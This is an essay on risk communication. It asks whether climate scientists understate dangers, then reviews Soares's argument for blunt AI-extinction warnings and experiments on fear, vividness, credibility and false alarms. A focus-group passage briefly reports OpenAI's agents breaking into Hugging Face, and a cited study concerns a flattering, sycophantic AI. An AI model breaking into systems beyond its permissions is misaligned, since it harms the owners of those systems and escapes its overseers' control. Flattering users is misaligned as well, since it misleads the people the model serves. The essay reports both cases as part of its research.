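The main evidence of understatement comes from projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, more than 50% above the projection. Warming was in the upper part of the projected range. A 2009 review by other scientists found that heavy rainfall, ocean heat, ice sheet melt, Arctic sea ice loss and sea level rise had all outpaced expectations.

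If each of those five projections had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the others, all five would have been too mild only one time in 32 (0.5^5). But ocean heat and melting ice sheets both raise sea levels, so three of the five misses are closely related. Counting those three as one leaves three independent misses, which would all be too mild one time in eight, and that is much weaker evidence of bias.

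Brysse and colleagues also reported errors of overstatement. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and its middle estimate of sea level rise was also too high. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those made by a panel of ten experts a few years later.

The sea has risen by about 3.4 millimetres a year on average since 1993, so the faster rate was not a brief fluctuation. But the IPCC's second report, published five years before the low projection of 2001, projected the rise well. Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, describes a study that compared the report with three decades of satellite data. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the report's most likely value was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets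 by 2 centimetres, but other errors presumably offset part of this, since the total was only 1 centimetre too low.

More recent projections show little sign of a general bias towards understatement. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that regional projections agreed with measurements, within the 90% confidence range, across 96% of the ocean's area. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, such as meltwater.

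In 2013, Brysse and colleagues counted the growth of emissions along the high-end scenarios as another sign of understatement, but that example has not held up well. In 2026, researchers revised an extreme scenario from a later set, and Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* explains that the world has not followed the most extreme path of fossil fuel growth. President Trump said the IPCC had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it doesn't own the scenarios, which come from the wider research community.

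### The ice sheet that the 2007 report left out

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of it changing much faster than computer models predicted. Brysse and colleagues describe four options for the report: use the models and warn readers about them, publish several rough estimates, call the figures a probable lower bound, or leave out any future acceleration in ice flow.

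They chose the last, and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report explained the omission, but a town planner who looked only at the range could have mistaken 0.59 metres for the worst case. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several of the report's authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had, and Brysse and colleagues accepted that this might be true.

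Nobody will know until 2100 whether the range was too low. In the IPCC's latest assessment, the graph *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* now has a separate dashed curve for ice-sheet processes that are unlikely but that scientists cannot rule out, which is close to what critics of the 2007 report wanted. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) notes that between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and the sea was probably several metres higher than today. That suggests how far the sea could rise, but not how fast. SciTechDaily describes a catastrophic collapse before 2100 as possible, uncertain and unlikely.

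### The Arctic ozone hole of 1992

In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone once sunlight returns. But the reactions also need clouds that form only in extreme cold, and the late winter was warmer than expected, so no hole appeared.

The *Washington Times* called NASA's warning of an Arctic ozone hole "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no similar case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too mild. In the winter of 2010–11, after prolonged extreme cold, an ozone hole comparable to some of those over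 Antarctica formed over the Arctic.

The episode shows that a failed warning can harm the people who gave it. The 1992 forecast was too alarming, so the episode isn't evidence that scientists understate dangers. The forecast's chemistry was right, and with the condition "if the cold lasts" it would still have been correct after the warm spell.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, gave more direct evidence in an interview. He said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". If so, those reports understated the danger their authors believed in. But Shanklin gave no figures, and this was one scientist's impression.

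### "Weak tea"

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2019) called these cases "weak tea" as evidence that scientists fear drama. In his view, they show that scientists prefer what they can quantify to what they can only describe. The 2007 authors could calculate how much water expands as it warms, but not how fast an ice sheet might break up, so they left the break-up out. He thought the lesson of 1992 was to state the conditions of a forecast more clearly.

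He added that plenty of scientists are happy to be dramatic. Some had extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and others had predicted imminent global cooling. Gavin had criticised the sea-ice forecasts because they had no basis in physics, not because they were dramatic. In 2005, he and his colleagues had made their own dramatic prediction, about Arctic ozone, which he considered a good one.

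A fellow scientist who signed himself Stefan replied that such forecasters are exceptions. Scientists who make bold predictions risk ridicule, and an assessment that needs consensus tends towards what everyone can accept. Another commenter, Urs Neu, argued that leaving out whatever the models can't handle still gives a biased impression of the worst case. Either way, the public may hear too mild an estimate. The remedies would differ, though. Clearly labelled rough estimates would help scientists who are reluctant to guess, but not those who fear sounding alarmist.

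Several kinds of data could decide between the two explanations:

- Researchers could list everything that past assessments left out for lack of a good model, and check whether each item later made the outlook worse or better. A preference for numbers should exclude good and bad news alike. This test is imperfect, because ice sheets can collapse faster than they grow, so the omissions may lean towards bad news for physical reasons.
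- Journals could send reviewers two versions of a paper with the same methods and the same uncertainty, one with an alarming result and one with an equally surprising but harmless result. If Gavin is right, reviewers should treat them alike.
- The IPCC could collect its authors' private estimates anonymously before they start drafting, then compare them with the published ones. This would test Shanklin's claim.

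Brysse and colleagues had interviews and a set of well-known cases, which are enough to suggest the hypothesis but can't separate it from Gavin's.

### Mild science, dramatic summaries

Understatement in a technical report can coexist with exaggeration in the news about it. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used AI models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. Some pairs compared the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and the rest compared the policymakers' summaries with coverage by ten large newspapers and broadcasters. At both steps the claims shifted modestly towards the severe end of the source's range but stayed within it. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible exaggeration, the policymakers' summaries added 4% to 13% and the media another 5% to 9%.

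In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reported those figures as preliminary but also wrote that the study "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. The study can't refute that idea, because it compares one text with another, not with what actually happened. If a technical report projects a rise of 20 to 60 centimetres and the sea rises by a metre, a summary that stresses the 60 is more severe than the report but still understates the rise. Brysse and colleagues were also describing a largely unintended bias. Still, the study is some evidence against a general aversion to drama among the IPCC's authors, since they help write the policymakers' summaries and could have stressed the milder end of the range.

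Some journalists have gone beyond the range. In 2018 the *Guardian* wrote that "we have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". *Asterisk* points out that the IPCC had given 2030 as the approximate deadline for holding warming to 1.5°C, not as the date of a catastrophe, and that diplomats chose the 1.5°C target.

### Soares on courage

Some people who fear AI think their own side understates the danger. In June 2025 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people worried about AI should say what they believe "loudly and often". His argument combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

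One objection to hedging is that it misreports what the speaker believes. Soares gave the example of someone who believes the danger is substantial but says that "in some unlikely but extreme cases" companies put civilisation at risk. That person is understating their own view, whatever the true risk is and however well listeners receive the sentence. By the same principle, someone who puts the risk at 2% should say 2%. Soares's principle is therefore harder to dispute than his estimate of the danger, and one commenter who rejected the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted it. The principle allows speakers to discuss smaller dangers, provided they don't let listeners think those are their main worry.

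Soares also claims that if you act as if your fear is shameful, listeners will treat it as shameful too. His only support for this in the post is that people are good at picking up social cues. A reader added that when they had talked about AI in an ashamed way, people had found them smug rather than concerned. That is one person's experience, and it suggests that listeners dislike an ashamed manner, not that they come to share the speaker's shame.

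The third claim is that plain speech works better. Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the others to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. The story suggests that a milder concern isn't always more welcome. But this official already held the stronger view, so the story is a poor guide to how plain speech affects people who don't.

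Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He was open about how selective this evidence was, since few of the celebrities they cold-emailed answered, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that blunt language doesn't repel every serious reader, but it doesn't establish that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody sent the same people a cautious version of the book.

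SB 1047 is an even less decisive case. This California bill, which was vetoed, would have required AI companies to file something like annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought a weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought it should have named the threat of extinction, because politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He asked why its drafters were requesting paperwork if they really expected everyone to die. He admitted that the evidence fitted both views. A commenter replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over.

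In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a campaigner from the protest group PauseAI said they had once hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. They changed their mind after the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material and nobody responded. The campaigner now wants every message to lead with extinction. The indirect approach failed here, but the artists never saw a message about extinction, which might have failed too.

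### Confident or obvious?

The most useful objection in the discussion was to Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. A commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of their view, but said that being at ease with it is different from acting as if the listener must already share it. Listeners who hear a disputed belief presented as obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may feel unable to ask why it is true. The commenter advised speakers to say plainly what they fear and to indicate which parts are harder to accept. For instance, "AI is a huge deal" needs less argument than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

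Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. He meant that people argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and forget to say that the race to build superintelligence is reckless at either figure. Another participant objected that the difference affects what to do. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think that a badly run campaign to stop AI would make things worse, just as Iranian leftists who rightly wanted the Shah gone did not get the government they hoped for.

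Soares's footnotes make his advice more modest than its title suggests. He uses "cowardice" to mean leaving out the main point, whatever the tone, and he recommends telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" before stating the belief. A speaker can follow that advice while talking calmly and giving an estimate with its uncertainty.

### What a calm voice is worth

If experts stay calm almost regardless of what they find, a listener learns very little from their calm. Suppose, with invented figures, that they speak calmly about 90% of real dangers and 95% of imaginary ones. A calm tone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and should lower a listener's belief in the danger only from 10% to about 9.5%. An alarmed tone from the same experts has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2, and should raise that belief from 10% to about 18%.

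A listener who has heard only measured voices from a restrained profession shouldn't conclude that there is nothing to fear, or that the experts are hiding something. Calm is more reassuring from experts who have shown that they will raise the alarm when they see a reason to. If such experts stay calm about 20% of real dangers and about 95% of imaginary ones, their calm should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that a danger is real from 10% to about 2%.

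## What experiments show about dramatic messages and credibility

Nate Soares supported blunt warnings with cases in which nobody had compared a blunt message with a calm one. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group a different message and comparing their answers. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the messages.

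The result still depends on what the researchers measure. Suppose that a dam inspector makes a dramatic speech to the families who live below the dam. It could affect them in four ways:

- Concern: they worry more about the dam.
- Belief: they think the dam is more likely to fail.
- Trust: they become more ready, or less ready, to believe what the inspector tells them. This is the inspector's credibility.
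- Action: they sign a petition, vote for repairs or move house.

If a frightening message raises concern in an experiment, that doesn't show that it made the speaker more credible. People who live below a dam may believe it is dangerous because they have seen a crack in it, and still think the inspector who warns them is incompetent. Others may worry constantly about a collapse they consider very unlikely.

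Many of these experiments are also a poor test of drama. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to present the same evidence in a dramatic form and a plain one. More often, they compare a warning with no warning, or with a message about something else, which mixes the effects of tone and content.

### Vivid stories and worry

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment that came fairly close to isolating the effect of vividness. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than stories that gave statistics. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this difference statistically explained the extra concern. That explanation is less secure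 than the main result, because being moved by a story may have led people to rate it as more vivid.

The finding suggests that a warning of human extinction may worry people less than a story about one person harmed by an AI system, because the warning is about everyone and has no identifiable victim.

Psychologists often compare results from different scales by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.8 moves them to about the 79th.

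Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, used this measure to study how close a danger feels. They used an AI system to help people write stories about their own lives under a future event, though neither event concerned AI risk. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). People who wrote such a story felt closer to the danger than people who read an expert's story on the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

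The effect on support for policy was much less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one raised support for the relevant policy by 0.16 standard deviations in the science funding experiment and 0.54 in the satellite security experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. But they also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the subject. A danger can feel much closer to people without changing what they want a government to do.

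### Belief in the danger

An experiment for a master's degree compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI among 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

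The frightening article raised estimates of extinction risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating on a 7-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But the hopeful article differed in information as well as tone. A reader who learns that people are working on a problem has a reason to think it less dangerous, so the lower estimates may have been a sensible response to evidence. The study also used only one article of each kind, and the student who wrote them cautioned that it had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

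In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless rose from 50% to 70%. The question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

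The rise was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, whose midpoints are 50% and 70%. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer each time, 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half the audience. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the missing answers and the social pressure, but they don't list the lack of a control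 group or Soares's own stake in the result as limitations.

People who knew less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates after the talk. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. These groups are tiny, but the personalised stories in *The As-If Machine* also tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the topic. It makes sense that one talk moves newcomers further, since they have heard few of the arguments before.

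Other audiences have changed their estimates less. A survey by AI Impacts, a research group, tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 people. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3% when people saw the arguments alone. When people also saw counterarguments, they lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which is another reason for caution about a one-range shift at Harvard.

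A pilot study by Noah Wilson had a more striking result. After a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. An article that short need not be frightening, so the result supports giving people an argument more than it supports dramatising it.

Specialists seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. One reading was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The third was an older essay on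 technological risk in general. The control was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

None of the readings had a clear effect. Readers tended to find Russell's the most convincing, but the differences between the readings were not statistically significant. One participant complained that a reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", the kind of reaction that people who distrust drama would predict.

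Field's survey was also too small to rule out a useful effect. 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per group. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be very large for one short article. Measuring the same people before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a small change. Beforehand, 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many had little room to agree more strongly.

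A dire message can also reduce belief in the threat it describes. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students at Berkeley an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire ending increased scepticism about global warming. Feinberg and Willer argued that a catastrophe which kills innocent people contradicts this belief, so people protect the belief by denying the catastrophe. In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is fair or that it isn't, then watched alarming videos about the climate. Those given the fair-world sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their emissions than the others.

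This is one of the few experiments that changed the ending of a message while keeping most of the content the same. But the effect appeared in only one part of a sample of 97, so it needs confirmation. If the effect is real, a warning that AI will kill everyone, including children, would severely challenge a belief in a just world. The people at Harvard who chose to hear that warning are unlikely to react this way.

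### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings even if people believe them, because they think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial making this objection: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

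*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total, all run in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as about concern, but their main questions were closer to belief. They asked participants how capable AI was of causing each problem, how likely the problem was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

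The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. Ratings of immediate harms also rose in February, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. They rose by 0.12 in June, but this was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, a 5% threshold would still produce three or four positive results by chance.

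In one contrary result from May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the correction this narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group in June also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

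*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes's announcement of it, which called the existential threat "sci-fi doom". Any bias the phrase reveals is against the people whom the result helps, which makes the result slightly more believable.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or deepfakes. They provide less evidence about distraction in institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited sitting days. To find out whether extinction warnings take time and money away from present harms, a researcher would have to compare coverage, hearings and grants before and after a prominent warning. Gary Marcus's complaint that melodrama distracts from cybercrime is partly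 about institutions, so the survey doesn't refute it.

### From fear to action

Outside AI, there is fairly strong evidence that frightening people can change what they do. *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with messages that used less fear or none. The researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. Fear appeals worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting change.

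People frightened of superintelligence have no step to take as obvious as a smoker's decision to quit, so the average effect of fear appeals may be a poor guide to the effect of extinction warnings. The experiment with 1,200 Americans gives some support to this. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference was not significant, and its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work. However, the frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Fear may draw people to a pause because it is simple and drastic, while supporting an agency also requires some trust in agencies.

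Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. An exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%. A deliberately gloomy message raised willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12.1%. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees, but none of the eleven made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

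The gloomy message did well on social media, which is experimental support for the claim that dramatic messages spread more easily. A campaigner who counts shares would conclude that gloom works very well. The message did less well on the tree-planting task, because that task required some effort.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of themes in messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The sets were drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked lowest overall.

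The method clearly ranks the six themes against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people, so even the lowest-ranked theme may be persuasive and the highest-ranked may not be. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a politician. Wording also affected the results. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the three messages about extinction are a small sample of the ways to talk about it. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with politics, so the theme that people find most compelling may not be the one that makes them act.

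Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, offer several reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers that resemble their own experience. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention and then triggers these defences. Their survey didn't test that explanation, and they discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many people could still remember the Second World War.

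People can also support action without accepting the extreme claim. Politico polled 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More people supported a pause in AI development (48%) than saw a significant risk or worse (37%). Without an earlier poll that asked the same questions, nobody can tell how much Coxon influenced these answers.

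### Trust in the person who warns

Participants in the master's experiment also rated the articles' credibility. The frightening article scored lower, and this partly offset the increase in perceived risk that fear produced. This is the most direct evidence that frightening language about AI reduces credibility, but readers were judging an article, not a person whose next warning they might hear.

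In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren (2015) ran five studies on warnings about more ordinary dangers. Participants compared two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a danger, and tended to think that source was more knowledgeable. Other negative information did not have the same effect, and participants did not judge the source of the warning more favourably in general.

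Both results can be right. When a stranger warns that a product may be dangerous, the claim is believable and listening takes little effort, so the stranger looks well informed. The claim that AI will kill everyone seems absurd to many listeners, who may suspect the speaker of wanting money or attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people treated Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither reaction suggests that the warning made him look more competent. But Axios was describing a public argument, where hostile reactions are easy to notice, not a representative sample.

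The closest thing to a test of trust in such speakers comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which liberal and conservative Americans reacted to messages about AI as they listened. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

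In August the consultancy replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to them. This suggests a documented event can persuade people who don't accept an executive's word.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The July result may reflect what conservatives think of those three men in particular, and a warning from a general or a pastor might have been received differently.

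Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation. Participants did not believe many of its claims about miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. Exaggeration can therefore fail on either side of the debate, although describing AI's benefits is different from claiming that the danger is imaginary.

Several recent experiments measure how warnings about AI affect trust in the AI, rather than trust in whoever gives the warning. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using chatbots for health questions reduced people's trust in the chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI inclined to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery lowered moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little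 effect on how far its advice swayed people.

### Confidence and stated uncertainty

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear listeners will stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified, using five experiments with 5,780 people. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. When a figure such as the unemployment rate came with a numerical range, people trusted the figure and its source almost as much as when it came alone. A verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

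The experiments favour "between 5% and 20%" over "nobody really knows", and they weaken Stephen Schneider's suggestion that scientists must say little about their doubts to be effective. But they tested statements about measured facts, mostly from sources that people already had some reason to trust. Listeners may be less accepting of a range around the chance of extinction, which reflects someone's judgement, than of a range around an unemployment figure, which reflects a known method of counting. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use a single number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside compare it with a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash.

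Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. Participants at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a minor detail. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about that detail, participants found the doubtful one more credible, because that witness had known which part of the testimony was weak.

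Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they had been. When that information was unavailable or expensive, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the records of confident advisers, which made them less likely to discover that an adviser had been inaccurate.

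Forecasts of extinction resemble the second situation because nobody can check their accuracy yet, whether they put the risk at 10% or at zero. On this evidence, speakers on either side can gain influence by sounding certain, at least until one of their shorter-term predictions fails. Both sides therefore have an incentive to overstate their confidence.

Polished writing may make a text more credible, as well as confident wording. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chain of AI models rewrote texts about artificial sweeteners. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Some of the rewriting had made the cautious text more assertive, so the gain could have come from style, certainty or both. The gain in credibility had less effect on what people said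 they would do.

### The experiment that is missing

The table sorts the main results by outcome. Only some of the comparisons come close to testing drama itself.

| Outcome | Study | Message and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* | Individual victims against statistics | Higher |
| Belief | Master's experiment, 1,200 people | Fear against hope, AI | Higher |
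| Belief | Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines against none | Higher |
| Belief | Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk | Higher, no control group |
| Belief | Field | Vivid scenario against other readings | No clear difference |
| Belief | Feinberg and Willer | Dire ending against solutions, climate | Lower for believers in a just world |
| Action | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear against less or no fear | Higher |
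| Action | Vlasceanu and colleagues | Gloomy message, climate | More sharing, no more tree planting |
| Action | Trippenbach and colleagues | Extinction against five other AI themes | Least compelling |
| Trust | Boyer and Parren | Source with a threat against one without | Seems more competent |
| Trust | Master's experiment, 1,200 people | Fear against hope, AI | Article less credible |
| Trust | Engagious | Executives' warnings, then a real incident | Executives failed to convince conservatives |

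Dramatic messages most reliably raise concern and get shared. They often strengthen belief in the danger too, but may weaken it among people who find the message intolerable. They can prompt action if people have something definite to do. Their effect on trust is the least certain. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which people judged someone who had warned them of extinction, even since the warnings of September 2026.

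Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could record a speaker presenting the same evidence and 10% risk estimate twice, once in plain words and once with vivid images and an urgent voice. They would ask participants how competent and honest the speaker seemed, then test whether they believed the speaker's next claim on a different subject. A second interview a month later would show whether any effect had lasted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 people in each group. With another 800 people, they could also test a speaker who puts the risk at one in a thousand and either explains why or calls the other side a cult.

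## False alarms and failed predictions

Most of these experiments measured how people respond to a single message. Outside the laboratory, people hear warnings for years and notice when nothing happens. A false alarm is a warning of a disaster that doesn't happen. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for cases where false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The term comes from Aesop's fable in which a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" two or three times when there is none, so nobody comes when a real wolf attacks the flock.

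An honest boy who judged the danger perfectly could have raised just as many false alarms as the boy who cried wolf, although the traditional moral of the fable is that people don't believe liars even when they tell the truth.

### Why most justified warnings are false alarms

Suppose that protection against a danger costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the danger has a probability of p. People who do nothing lose p × L on average, so protection is worth buying if p × L is greater than C. A forecaster should therefore warn them when

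p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1%, so a 2% danger warrants a warning. If an inspector gives 100 such warnings, about 98 will be false alarms. Families who respond to all of them will pay 100 in total, while families who ignore them all will lose about 200. The first group does better, even though nearly all of its precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

The rule in this form assumes that protection always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%, and the same warning is only just worth acting on. The rule is also easy to abuse, because a large enough loss brings C/L so close to zero that almost any vague fear seems to justify action. Someone who applies the rule to human extinction still has to defend their estimate of p and show that the proposed measure would reduce p.

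In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, which circulates in the rationalist community, the villagers run out, find no wolf, and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong and he is an alarmist. A single false alarm is weak evidence of that, because even if the boy is right about the 5%, there will be no wolf 95% of the time. Sixty warnings in a row without a wolf would give the villagers good reason to think his estimate too high, because such a run has a probability of about 5% if the chance of a wolf is 5% each time (0.95^60), but about 74% if it is only 0.5%.

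### When listeners stop responding

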